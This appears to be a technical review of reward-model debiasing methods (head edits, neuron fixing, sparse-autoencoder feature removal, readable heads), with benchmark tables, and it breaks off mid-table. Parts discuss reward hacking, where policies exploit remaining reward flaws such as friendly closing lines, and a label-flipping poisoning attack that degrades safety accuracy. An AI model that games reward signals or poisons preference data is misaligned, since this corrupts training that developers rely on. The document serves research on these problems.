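For a new dataset, the method computes two numbers per attribute: the size of the covariance between the original score and the attribute's coordinate, and how much the stored edit would change the scores on average. These numbers have different units, so the method ranks the attributes on each and adds the two ranks. The attribute with the lowest total has priority. If length ranks first on covariance and third on score change, its total is 4. If formatting ranks second and first, its total is 3, so it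 has priority over length.

BIASREDUCER-S applies only the top edit. BIASREDUCER-M adds edits in list order, up to four, and checks after each addition that the combined edit lowers accuracy on the held-out pairs by no more than two points. If the drop is larger, the method weakens the new edit, then the earlier ones, and skips that attribute if neither works.

Because the edits come one after another, a later edit can partly undo an earlier one. Suppose w = (2, 1), the length vector is (1, 0) and the formatting vector is (1, 1). Removing length at strength 1 gives (0, 1). Removing formatting then gives (−0.5, 0.5), which has no sensitivity to formatting but now penalises length. Reversing the order gives (0, −0.5), which has no sensitivity to length but penalises formatting. HARVE and Fein's edits avoid this problem by first finding perpendicular directions that span the same subspace as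 the original vectors.

### The three benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested the method on three sets of pairs of replies. One is RM-Bench-Hard, the hard split of RM-Bench, where the wrong reply always has the more elaborate style.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, which covers twelve kinds of bias. Seven concern the surface of a response: length, appeals to authority, attractive formatting, assertiveness, sycophancy, emotional tone and concrete detail. For these seven, a language model rewrote pairs of responses that people had already judged, removing the feature from the better response and adding it to the worse one. A stronger model then judged the rewritten pairs, and the team kept the 2,380 on which it agreed with the original human choice. Nearly half of these pairs concern authority, emotional tone or concrete detail, for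 which BIASREDUCER has no matching attribute.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish bias from plain error by counting how many correct judgements become wrong after the rewriting. Attractive formatting reversed between 20% and 50% of correct judgements in the seven reward models they tested, while appeals to authority reversed between 4% and 12%. BIASREDUCER's results on this benchmark are ordinary accuracies, which don't separate bias from plain error.

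Liu and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict from votes on Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. They kept 1,000 pairs in which the voter preferred the shorter answer and the other answer was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting.

### Results

The table shows accuracy averaged over five reward models. The two middle columns are retraining baselines. One adapts RRM, an existing method that trains on augmented preference pairs, and the other trains on rewritten responses that target the same attributes as BIASREDUCER.

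| Benchmark | Unedited | RRM-style training | Training on rewrites | BIASREDUCER-S | BIASREDUCER-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.7% | 54.5% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 37.0% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 70.5% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

The multi-edit version gained 8.3 points on RM-Bench-Hard, 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. Both versions improved on the unedited model in every case. RRM-style training did better on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five models, by 1.6 and 3.7 points.

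Much of the average gain on Arena comes from RM-Mistral-7B, which rose from 20.3% to 56.1%. The other four models gained 13.5 points on average. The RM-Bench gain depends on how the domains are weighted. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the official score weights chat, code, maths and safety equally, but the averages in *BIASREDUCER* don't. With equal weights, the gain would be 10.6 points.

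The other two benchmarks share a weakness with RM-Bench's hard split, in that the answer with more of the attribute is always the wrong one. On Arena-StyleConflict, a rule that always picked the shorter answer would score 100%. The paper gives no results for RM-Bench's easy or normal splits, where an over-correction could show up. In an extreme example from Sun and colleagues, a crude correction for formatting raised a Skywork model's accuracy on the hard split from 47.3% to 81.5% but lowered its accuracy on the easy split from 88.9% to 20.8%.

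Overall accuracy could hide a large gain and a large loss that offset each other. Suppose that voters prefer the longer answer in roughly 60% of the Arena pairs that differ this much in length. An 18-point gain on the other 40% would add 7.2 points to overall accuracy, but a 12-point loss on the 60% would cancel it.

The accuracy limit is the main evidence against a collapse of this kind. An edited model can lose at most two points on the held-out pairs, which are ordinary preference data and include cases where the longer response is better. For GRM-Llama3.1-8B, a single edit at strength 1 would have gained 22.8 points on RM-Bench-Hard, but the limit apparently forced a weaker edit, which gained 9.2. Losing two points of ordinary accuracy may be acceptable for these improvements, but the method picks the largest permitted strength, so a developer should expect to lose most of those two points.

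*BIASREDUCER* describes HARVE and Fein's null-space projection as fixed corrections but tests neither. The same team tested RM-Mistral-7B in both its HARVE and BIASREDUCER papers, and the model's RM-Bench-Hard gain was 20.7 points with HARVE and 10.7 with BIASREDUCER-M (11.1 with equal weights). This difference doesn't show that HARVE is better, because Liu and colleagues could see RM-Bench accuracy when they chose HARVE's edit strengths. A direct comparison of all three methods would take little compute, since they change only w.

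### How much does the choice of edits matter?

The next table compares choosing edits for each dataset with using one edit everywhere. It gives the average gain in points.

| Edits applied | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sycophancy | 3.9 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Always the attribute that did best on the held-out pairs | 6.6 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| One chosen per dataset | 6.2 | 15.7 | 6.0 |
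| Up to four chosen per dataset | 8.3 | 18.0 | 6.9 |
| Up to six chosen per dataset | 8.4 | 17.4 | 7.1 |

Choosing a single edit for each dataset helped on JudgeBiasBench, where the method chose separately for each of the seven kinds of bias. It beat the sycophancy edit, the better of the two fixed edits there, in three models and tied with it in the other two. On Arena-StyleConflict, it beat the other fixed edit in three models and lost to it in two. On RM-Bench-Hard, that other fixed edit did slightly better on average.

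When the method can combine six of the seven edits, it has little left to choose, but the gains are about the same as with four. This suggests that applying nearly all the edits within the accuracy limit works as well as selecting carefully. The ranking still seems to matter, since it determines which edits use up the limit first. Ranking by score change alone reduced the JudgeBiasBench gain from 6.9 points to 3.0. Ranking by covariance alone raised it to 7.4, but reduced the gain on RM-Bench-Hard to 5.5.

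Liu and colleagues also used the labels afterwards to find the most helpful single edit for each model and kind of bias in JudgeBiasBench. The multi-edit version had chosen that edit in 30 of 35 cases, while picking four edits at random would include it in 20. Choosing an edit takes few responses. The single-edit version picked the same attribute as it did with the full data 89% of the time when given 100 pairs for each kind of bias, and 97% of the time when given 200.

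Using a separate strength for each attribute, instead of a strength of 1 for every edit, raised the single-edit gain from 12.6 to 15.7 points on Arena-StyleConflict and from 4.1 to 6.0 on JudgeBiasBench, but lowered it from 7.7 to 6.2 on RM-Bench-Hard.

The encoder's settings matter more. Keeping a quarter of the coordinates active instead of half cut the multi-edit gains to 5.6, 7.4 and 1.7 points on RM-Bench-Hard, Arena-StyleConflict and JudgeBiasBench. Keeping three quarters active gave gains of 5.7, 10.6 and 4.1 points. A developer can't tune this setting on unlabelled data, so gains on new data could be smaller than the headline figures.

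### Do the edits act on the attributes they are named after?

For Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, the method ranked the sycophancy edit first on RM-Bench-Hard. This is odd because the benchmark's replies differ in correctness, detail and formatting, and have little to do with agreeing with a user. The edit still raised accuracy by 4.4 points, so it must have changed the model's response to something other than sycophancy.

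An ablation supports the same conclusion. When Liu and colleagues removed the training signal from natural variation, the average correlation between coordinates and their attributes fell from 0.55 to 0.17. The multi-edit version still gained 7.1 points on RM-Bench-Hard and 13.7 on Arena-StyleConflict, most of the original improvement. On JudgeBiasBench, where the biases are more varied, the gain fell from 6.9 to 2.8. Removing the rewrites did less harm overall, leaving gains of 6.6, 14.7 and 5.8 points on the three benchmarks, in that order.

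The algebra suggests why the names matter so little. If we ignore the step that keeps only the largest coordinates, each coordinate is e · h plus a constant, where e is a vector of encoder weights. Its covariance with the hidden state is then

C = Σe

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Multiplying by Σ stretches e along the directions in which hidden states vary most. Covariance vectors for quite different attributes can therefore end up pointing in similar directions, and if one of those directions is general elaborateness, almost any of the edits will help on a benchmark where elaborate responses are wrong. Repeating the experiment with randomly chosen coordinates would show how much of the gain has this origin.

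Computing C and the strengths from within-pair differences reduced the multi-edit gains to 4.8 points on RM-Bench-Hard, 1.0 on Arena-StyleConflict and −0.1 on JudgeBiasBench. This is hard to explain, because differences within pairs should give cleaner directions than responses pooled across prompts. Perhaps these directions contain more of what separates good responses from bad ones, so the accuracy limit permits only weak edits. Comparing the chosen strengths would test this.

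### What scores alone cannot reveal

Two groups of users might send the same prompts and receive the same responses, but one group wants full explanations and the other wants short answers. The hidden states and scores are identical, so BIASREDUCER computes the same rankings and makes the same edit for both. If the edit reduces the reward for length, it could help the second group and harm the first. No method that uses only responses and scores can choose a different edit for each group, however good its encoder is.

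Even a perfect reward model can look biased by this test. If good replies tend to be longer, its scores will covary with length, and the method would treat that covariance as a reason to edit.

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) introduced an earlier correction that needs no labels. They fit a curve of score against length over a batch of responses and subtract it from the scores. (When Shinoda and colleagues tested this correction, it reversed FsfairX's length bias.) The method explicitly assumes that the expected difference in true quality between two responses is zero, whatever their lengths, so any trend of score with length is bias. The BIASREDUCER paper doesn't state such an assumption, but treating a strong covariance as a reason to edit makes sense only if something like it is roughly true.

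For length, it is at best partly true. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a 2025 analysis of Arena votes, Chen, Chiang and colleagues found that length predicted which answer won far better than any other style feature they measured, with a coefficient of 0.238 against 0.029 for headings. But better chatbots may also write longer answers. In a blog analysis of the votes used to build Arena-StyleConflict, Andy Liu (2026) found that the coefficient for word count fell by 76% when the two chatbots were about equally strong. Much, but not all, of the apparent preference for length therefore seems to reflect quality.

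What remains could still reflect real quality. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues) splits a response's win rate into a part that doesn't depend on length, such as correctness, and a part that reflects how much information the response contains. Whether extra information counts as quality or as bias depends on the user. Arena similarly notes that, in its own correction for style, the choice of what to treat as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation.

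The right edit also depends on the attribute. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's and found a gap of about 15% for structured formatting, but more than 50% for vagueness and jargon. Removing a reward model's preference for structure might therefore mostly remove a preference that people share. The size of a covariance doesn't show which preferences people share.

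BIASREDUCER uses human preferences only in its accuracy limit, and these come from the original dataset. If the people whose preferences it records care less about thoroughness than the new users do, the limit will allow too strong an edit.

A developer can test an edit with a small number of new labels. An edit changes accuracy only through the pairs whose order it reverses, so people need to judge only those pairs. Suppose the edit reverses 300 pairs in a dataset of 2,000, and people judge a random 100 of the 300. If they agree with the new order in 65, the estimated gain in accuracy is (0.65 − 0.35) × 300 / 2,000, or 4.5 percentage points. If they agree in only 40, the estimate is a loss of 3 percentage points for these users.

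## Can a bias be edited before it reaches the head?

A head edit acts on the final hidden state, and by then the backbone may have mixed a bias with a useful feature. Suppose an early layer stores formatting and clarity as separate numbers, f and c, and later layers add them into a single number, f + c. The head has one weight for the sum, so halving the reward for formatting also halves the reward for clarity. An edit to the early layer could set f to zero and leave c unchanged.

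Some earlier results may reflect this kind of mixing. In a chat model that Vennemeyer and colleagues studied, the directions for justified and unjustified agreement were nearly perpendicular at layer 25 but partly aligned from layer 30 onwards. The hedging direction that Fein and colleagues deleted from Skywork-Llama-8B accounted for about three quarters of the average score gap between right and wrong replies, far more than hedging alone should.

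The effects of early edits are harder to predict, though. A developer can calculate exactly how a head edit will change any score, but after an edit at layer 3 of 32, another 29 non-linear layers process the result, so the developer has to run the model to see how scores change. Later layers may also rely on the deleted feature, for example to work out where a block of code ends.

### Fixing neurons at a typical value

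CIRM (causal intervention for reward models), which Shinoda and colleagues published in April 2026, edits individual neurons. It targets five features of a reply that a program can measure: length in characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold-text markers, and the share of the reply's tokens that also appear in the prompt.

To find the neurons, Shinoda and colleagues run 500 pairs from RewardBench through the reward model and record every neuron's activity at the last token. For each feature, they compute its rank correlation with each neuron's activity, then select the k neurons with the highest correlations and the k with the lowest. When the model scores new replies, they replace each selected neuron's activity with its median over the 500 pairs, which worked better than replacing it with zero.

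"Neuron" here includes the numbers in attention queries as well as those inside the MLPs. The edit covers 1.7% of the roughly 1.25 million neurons in GRM, a reward model with two billion parameters, and less than 0.1% of the 2.2 million in FsfairX.

The reasoning behind CIRM comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. A reply can affect its score through the selected neurons or by any other route. An ordinary comparison of two replies, x₁ and x₂, includes both routes. If m is the activity of the selected neurons, the score gap is

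r(x₁, m₁) − r(x₂, m₂)

which statisticians call the total effect. CIRM sets the neurons to the same medians, m*, for both replies:

r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*)

This is the controlled direct effect, the difference that remains when the selected neurons can't differ between the replies.

However, the selected neurons may encode more than the bias. Thorough replies tend to be long, so a neuron that tracks thoroughness will correlate with length, and CIRM may hold it fixed. The correlations also pool replies to different prompts, so a neuron that responds to code could be selected because answers about code are long. The bias may also reach the score in other ways. The method considers activity only at the last token, and later layers can pick up the length again by attending to earlier tokens.

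On the question about autumn leaves, the edit lowers the score of the false reply about an "autumn hormone" by 0.094 and that of the correct reply by only 0.016, so the correct reply now scores higher.

Most benchmark changes are under one point. The table compares CIRM with a simple length penalty, which subtracts one point for every 1,000 characters. The first two numeric columns show results on subsets of RewardBench.

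| Model and correction | Preferred answer is longer | Preferred answer is shorter | All of RewardBench | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench hard | RM-Bench overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, unedited | 89.9 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 86.7 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM, length penalty | 88.1 | 91.0 | 89.1 | 84.0 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| GRM, CIRM | 90.2 | 89.4 | 89.1 | 86.2 | 47.6 | 68.6 |
| FsfairX, unedited | 95.1 | 77.9 | 86.7 | 88.4 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
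| FsfairX, length penalty | 93.5 | 85.1 | 89.7 | 82.4 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 95.3 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 89.0 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

When the preferred answer is the shorter one, CIRM raises FsfairX's accuracy from 77.9% to 78.0%, which is one more correct pair out of about 1,210, judging by the exact percentages. The length penalty raises accuracy on these pairs to 85.1% but lowers it by 1.7 points on pairs where the preferred answer is longer.

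CIRM's results on the other features are similar. When the preferred answer has fewer paragraph breaks, accuracy falls by 1.1 points in GRM and 0.7 in FsfairX. In FsfairX, the length penalty beats CIRM even on the subsets for paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and overlap with the prompt, probably because these features vary with length.

Shinoda and colleagues stress that CIRM avoids the usual trade-off, in which a correction helps on one kind of pair and hurts on the opposite kind. That is largely true, but an edit that changes very little would avoid it too. (Policies trained on the edited models' labels did improve on most measures.)

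The method for choosing k may explain why FsfairX changed so little. An automatic search tried 100 combinations of values between 50 and 5,000, using the same 500 pairs. It selected 5,000 for both length and paragraph breaks in GRM, but nothing above 500 in FsfairX. Larger edits may have lowered FsfairX's accuracy on those pairs, as we would expect if the neurons also carried useful information.

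In both models, the neurons most strongly correlated with these features are mostly in early layers. The exception is prompt overlap in FsfairX, whose different pattern Shinoda and colleagues suggest may come from summarisation data in the model's training. Most of the length neurons are in attention queries, while the neurons for other features are often in the MLPs.

This fits the idea that the network picks up surface features early. Nadaf's patching experiments also pointed to early layers, though the copying method may have exaggerated those effects. But a neuron's correlation with length doesn't show that the score depends on that neuron. Early layers process words and punctuation, so even an unbiased reward model would probably have neurons there that track exclamation marks.

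### Removing formatting features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these into distinct features. SteerRM (Sun et al., March 2026) uses such features to remove a preference for Markdown formatting.

They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown and then strip out the markup without changing the words. Each pair differs only in formatting, so it isolates the bias well. For each feature, they averaged its activity over the tokens of each version and subtracted the plain version's average from the formatted one's. They ranked features by how large this difference was and how little it varied between pairs, and kept the top ten. Many of the high-ranking features respond to specific symbols, such as the double asterisks that mark bold text.

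When the reward model scores a reply, SteerRM edits the hidden states at the layers that contain these features. It encodes each token's hidden state, sets the chosen features to zero, and decodes the result. The remaining layers then process the edited hidden state as usual.

The next table shows the effect on six reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Reward model | RM-Bench hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
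|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 → 56.5 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 88.9 → 83.9 | 70.3 → 71.5 |
| QRM | 47.5 → 54.9 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 87.8 → 81.1 | 69.5 → 69.1 |
| URM | 53.7 → 61.0 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 83.9 → 78.3 | 70.5 → 70.8 |
| AllenAI, from the base model | 51.0 → 54.4 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 85.5 → 81.3 | 69.9 → 69.2 |
| AllenAI, from the instruct model | 43.8 → 50.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 90.7 → 87.1 | 70.1 → 70.8 |
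| Tulu 3 | 33.9 → 44.2 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 91.9 → 86.4 | 66.5 → 68.1 |

Accuracy rises by an average of 7.3 points on the hard split and falls by 5.1 on the easy one, while overall accuracy rises by only about half a point. The average gap between the two splits shrinks from 42 points to 30, so the edit removes a good part of the models' dependence on style. It couldn't remove all of that dependence, because the elaborate replies in RM-Bench are also longer and more detailed.

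The normal split is the best check for damage because both replies have the same style. Accuracy there falls in all six models, by one point on average. Sun and colleagues describe this as stable, which is fair for such a small loss, but a drop in every model suggests that the edit removes some useful information.

The method also worked on a Gemma-based reward model, raising hard-split accuracy from 39.1% to 44.8%. To test another bias, Sun and colleagues added polite phrases to the wrong replies in 200 maths and coding pairs. Skywork's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%, and removing politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

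### What reconstruction costs

A sparse autoencoder reproduces a hidden state only approximately. Write the state as h = ĥ + e, where ĥ is the reconstruction and e is the error. If zⱼ is the activity of feature j and dⱼ is its decoder vector, SteerRM passes on

ĥ − Σ zⱼdⱼ

with the sum taken over the chosen features. It therefore discards e as well as the formatting features. Even with no features removed, replacing a hidden state with its reconstruction moved Skywork's score by 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer. In the later version that Nadaf examined, the average gap between preferred and rejected replies was 4.5 to 9.4 points, so an error of this size could reverse close pairs, unless it moves both scores the same way.

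A developer could keep the error term by subtracting the features from the original state, which gives h − Σ zⱼdⱼ. Sun and colleagues instead use the full reconstruction so that the edited state stays close to states the dictionary can represent. Their main comparison omits a model that reconstructs its hidden states without removing any features. Including one would show how much of the loss on the normal split comes from reconstruction error.

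The error also limits where the method can work. The dictionaries come from the original Llama model and describe the reward model's hidden states well only in the first ten layers. In later layers, the reconstruction error grows by orders of magnitude, probably because reward training changed those layers more.

Sun and colleagues therefore searched only the first ten layers, numbered 0 to 9, and found most of the top 100 formatting features in layers 1 to 3. They conclude that the network encodes formatting in its shallow layers and mixes it with content higher up. The claim about shallow layers is well supported within the range they searched, but they couldn't have found formatting features in later layers.

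### Does the edit need sparse features?

Sun and colleagues also tried a simpler edit. They averaged the difference between formatted and plain hidden states at each layer and subtracted that average from every hidden state. This reduced overall accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5% across the six models. They conclude that effective debiasing requires sparse features.

The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because the simpler edit has two avoidable faults. It subtracts the same vector from every reply, including replies with no formatting, whereas a projection subtracts only as much of the direction as a reply contains. (At the final hidden state, subtracting one fixed vector would change both scores equally and leave their order alone.)

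The simpler edit also subtracts the full average difference at each of several layers. The residual stream carries each subtraction forward, so they add up and remove far more formatting than the replies had. That would explain why Skywork became strongly biased towards plain replies and did far better on the hard split than on the easy one. A fairer test would project out the formatting direction at only one early layer.

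The same features can also affect two models very differently. Sun and colleagues identified features in Skywork and then removed them from Tulu 3. Tulu 3's accuracy rose by 28.4 points on the hard split but fell by 37.7 on the easy split and 10.4 on the normal split. So a shared dictionary can save a developer from learning new features, but they still have to choose and test the edit on each model.

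Using 100 pairs instead of 500 to find the features still left Skywork's overall accuracy slightly above the unedited model's, but it cut the gain on the hard split from 9.2 points to 1.4. With 50 pairs, only three of the ten chosen features were the same as with 500, and overall accuracy fell by 3.9 points.

### Using features to change the training data

Features can also help developers choose training data. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained two small reward models on about 102,000 preference pairs about safety. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on hidden states from three quarters of the way through each network.

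To find features related to safety, they added up each feature's activity over all the chosen replies (A₊) and all the rejected ones (A₋) and computed

s = (A₊ − A₋) / (A₊ + A₋ + C)

where the constant C stops rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest positive or negative s for relevance to safety, and the team kept 32 with the top rating.

A preference pair then scores high if its chosen reply activates the safe features more and the unsafe features less than its rejected reply does. To test these scores, Shi and colleagues reversed the labels on the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models on the altered data.

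Reversing 5% of the labels, on pairs chosen using the features, lowered the smaller model's accuracy on safety from 92.3% to 71.8%, while its accuracy on ordinary chat rose slightly, from 89.4% to 91.3%. Reversing random labels had almost no effect on safety. Choosing pairs by the gap between the reward model's two scores lowered safety accuracy to 77.7%, but it also lowered chat accuracy to 57.5%. The features were therefore useful for finding the pairs that affected safety in particular. Reversing 0.5% of the labels, or about 500 pairs, lowered safety accuracy by nine points, so an attacker could use this method too.

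The helpful version had a smaller effect. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger one. Removing more pairs did not improve accuracy further.

These experiments show that SAFER's features work well for sorting training data, but not that the reward model's score depends on them, because SAFER never edits the features inside the model. A text classifier trained to recognise safe replies might sort the data equally well, and Shi and colleagues don't compare SAFER with one. SAFER could usefully be extended to reward hacking by finding the training pairs that teach a preference for length or false authority and removing them before training.

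### A head with readable weights

In an ordinary reward head, each of the 4,096 weights multiplies a number that has no obvious meaning. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces SARM, which applies the head to sparse features instead.

They first train a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states halfway through a Llama-3 model, using the last token of each of 50 million text sequences. Next, they discard the second half of the network and attach a reward head to the autoencoder's features. Finally, they freeze the autoencoder and train the remaining layers and the head on 80,000 preference pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The score is

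r = Σ wᵢzᵢ

where zᵢ is the activity of feature i. For the version based on an eight-billion-parameter model, there are 65,536 features, but at most 192 are active for any reply. SARM is therefore still a scalar reward model with a linear head, and a developer can list the features that contributed to a score.

This version scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2. An ordinary Skywork model trained on data from the same collection scored 71.8%, though it has nearly twice as many parameters. Readable features therefore don't have to reduce accuracy. The four newer models that Fein and colleagues edited averaged 81.1% before editing, so SARM isn't among the best. Giving the encoder random starting weights reduced SARM's score to 68.4%, so the learned features help. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for an ordinary head on the same half of the network, so we can't tell whether SARM's gain over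 the Skywork model comes from the features or the shorter network.

They also tried attaching the head at different depths of a smaller model with 28 layers:

| Layer | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| 7 | 36.2% |
| 10 | 53.6% |
| 14 | 62.5% |
| 21 | 64.2% |
| 28 | 62.9% |

Guessing would score about 25% on most of the benchmark, so the network barely separates good responses from bad ones after seven layers. By the halfway point, it separates them about as well as it does at the end. This gives some support to early edits, because they have less to damage if the formatting features form in the first few layers and most information about quality forms later.

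### Changing one readable weight

To test whether the weights work as labelled, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safety by a constant. The scores of good replies to safety prompts rose, while the scores of all other replies hardly changed.

Part of this result is guaranteed. Multiplying wᵢ by c changes a reply's score by

(c − 1)wᵢzᵢ

which is zero whenever the feature is inactive. The experiment therefore tests only whether the feature is active on the right replies. It does so imperfectly, because the comparison group combines bad replies to safety prompts with replies on every other subject. If the bad safety replies had shifted upwards too, the change could have been hard to see in the whole group. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether accuracy on safety prompts improved, which depends on the gap between good and bad replies to the same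 prompt.

The feature labels, which GPT-4o wrote after reading texts that activate each feature, can also mislead. Feature 60427 has a positive weight, and GPT-4o linked it to communication, privacy and ethics. It activates on a warning never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also on a stock closing line that invites further questions. Another feature with a positive weight, labelled "general advice", activates on a passage that ends by wishing the user happy reading. A policy could increase its reward through such features by adding a friendly last sentence, and a developer who read only the labels might not notice.

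SAFER has a similar problem. GPT-4o described SAFER's top-ranked feature as promoting harmful or discriminatory content, but the feature was more active in the chosen replies, which are supposed to be safer. Perhaps it responds to the subject of harm, including in refusals. A developer should therefore read the texts that activate a feature before changing a weight, and measure how the change affects matched pairs.

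A related method, *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), leaves the language model frozen. It selects 256 features that are active more often in good replies than in bad ones, or the reverse, and measures how far the model's hidden state points along each. A small network with 130,000 weights turns these measurements into a score. With only 1,000 labelled examples for each task, SparseRM outperformed most of the conventional reward models that the team trained on the same data. But because the small network is non-linear, no single weight gives a feature's effect on the score, so the reward is harder to edit than SARM's.

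### Training a model to separate quality from bias

Developers can also try to separate quality from bias during training. ODIN, an early example published by Lichang Chen and colleagues in 2024, adds heads so that length and quality can be handled separately. The Bayesian non-negative reward model of Duan and colleagues doesn't require anyone to name the bias. It represents each reply as a list of factors and multiplies them by shared weights, with no negative values in either. Training pushes most of these values towards zero, in the hope that the factors for bias will lose their weight. In a two-billion-parameter model, this reduced the correlation between length and score on RM-Bench's hard split from 0.49 to 0.12. However, the published averages imply that accuracy on that split rose only from 33.6% to about 36%, while accuracy on the easy split rose from 76.4% to 82.9%. The gap between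 the splits grew slightly, so the model still depended heavily on style when it compared two replies to the same prompt.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) specifies which bias to reduce. While the reward model trains, a second network uses the hidden states for a pair of replies to predict how the replies differ in an attribute such as length. The training loss penalises the reward model for hidden states that allow this prediction. Unlike a linear projection, this penalty can also reduce non-linear traces of the attribute.

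Deciding what counts as bias remains difficult even with training. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can recover the unbiased factors behind a text under certain conditions. When the bias is known, the paper defines those factors as the ones statistically independent of the bias. If thorough answers tend to be long, thoroughness isn't independent of length, so it counts as biased by this definition. When the bias is unknown, the proof requires that no biased factor influences every human judge. If all the judges preferred longer answers, the method couldn't distinguish length from a real sign of quality.

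### How these methods compare with head edits

| Method | Data needed | Added cost when scoring | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head edit | From about 150 matched pairs (HARVE) to tens of thousands of preference pairs (BIASREDUCER) | None | Restore the old w |
| CIRM | 500 labelled pairs | Small, to overwrite some neurons | Stop overwriting them |
| SteerRM | 100 to 500 formatted and plain pairs, plus a dictionary for the same base model | An autoencoder at each edited layer | Switch off the autoencoders |
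| SAFER | The original preference data and an autoencoder | None | Retrain on the old data |
| SARM | 80,000 preference pairs and 50 million text sequences | Lower than the full model's, because half the layers are gone | Restore single weights, but keep a copy of the original model |
| Bayesian non-negative model | 40,000 preference pairs in the main tests | Small | Retrain |

SteerRM needs extra memory during scoring for every layer a developer edits. The encoder for one layer has 131,072 × 4,096 weights, or about 537 million, and the decoder has the same number. Together they add about 13% per edited layer to the memory an eight-billion-parameter model needs.

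Head edits also take much less compute to tune. They don't change the final hidden states, so a developer can run the backbone once, store h for every reply, and calculate the scores for any direction and edit strength from the stored vectors. After an edit in an early layer, the rest of the network has to run again for every setting. Shinoda and colleagues tried 100 combinations for CIRM, and testing that many head edits would take minutes or less.

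None of these papers compares its method with a head edit built from the same texts. SteerRM's formatted and plain versions would be ideal for this comparison, because the difference between their mean final hidden states gives a direction that can be removed from w. A developer could adjust how much of that direction to remove until accuracy on the hard split improves as much as it does with SteerRM, then compare how much accuracy each method loses on the normal split. If the head edit lost much more, that would be good evidence that the network mixes formatting with quality before the last layer.

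## Do the edits hold when a policy is selected or trained with the edited model?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from fixed pairs of replies, which were not written to get a high score from the edited model. Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning favor the replies that score highest, and these may be of a kind that no benchmark contains. A reward model could rank 95% of ordinary pairs correctly and still give its highest scores to bad replies.

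### Why a search could get around an edit

The argument has five steps, some more certain than others:

1. The edited head still rewards something. Unless w′ is zero, moving a hidden state along w′ raises the score, whether or not the reply improves. This follows from the algebra.
2. Optimisation shifts the policy towards high scores. Suppose that training penalises drift from the starting policy π₀ with weight β. The ideal policy then gives each reply a probability proportional to π₀ × exp(r / β). This is a proved result, though real training only approximates the ideal.
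3. The edit's guarantee covers only the data behind it, and a trained policy writes different replies with different hidden states. The covariance between length and score can certainly return there. Only experiments can show how much of it does.
4. A fixed benchmark can't rule this out. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score on a fixed set of replies can separate three outcomes: the correction works, the policy exploits another bias instead, or the correction goes too far and makes replies worse. This holds even for someone who knows the true quality of every reply in the set.
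5. In practice, the policy finds a remaining flaw and its replies get worse. This step is a conjecture. It depends on whether the policy can write text that moves the hidden state along w′ without being better, and whether training finds such text before the drift penalty stops it.

The proof in step 4 shows what can happen but not how often it does. Two situations can match on every benchmark pair and differ only in the replies a trained policy would write. The same paper proves that researchers can distinguish the three outcomes once they test replies from optimised policies and track several features at once.

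The formula in step 2 also shows how step 3 can happen. Write η for 1 / β, so that a larger η means more pressure to score highly. For a single prompt, the policy's average of any attribute a, such as length, changes at the rate

dE[a] / dη = Cov(a, r)

where the covariance is over the policy's own replies at that level of pressure. An edit that removes this covariance for the starting policy therefore keeps length steady at first. As the policy changes, the covariance can come back.

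Suppose that the starting policy is equally likely to write any of four replies. Two are short and score 2 each, and two are long and score 0 and 4. Long and short replies have the same average score, so the covariance is zero and the edit seems to have worked. But if best-of-4 selection draws four replies from this policy, the winner is a long one about 69% of the time, up from 50%. At η = 1, the ideal policy writes long replies 79% of the time. (The long reply that scores 4 may deserve it. Equal averages just don't make selection neutral about length.)

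### Picking the best of 64 replies

Best-of-N is the simplest test, because the policy doesn't change. To test their length edit this way, Fein and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct write 64 replies to each of 293 AlpacaEval prompts, and built a length direction by contrasting the two longest replies with the two shortest. Each reward model then picked one of 64 replies to each of 512 new prompts. For maths, they estimated the direction on 512 GSM8K questions and tested it on another 807.

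The table gives the average correlation between score and length among replies to the same AlpacaEval prompt. The win rate is how often a judge favoured the edited model's picks over the unedited model's, after a statistical adjustment for length.

| Reward model | Length correlation, before → after | Win rate of the edited model | GSM8K accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
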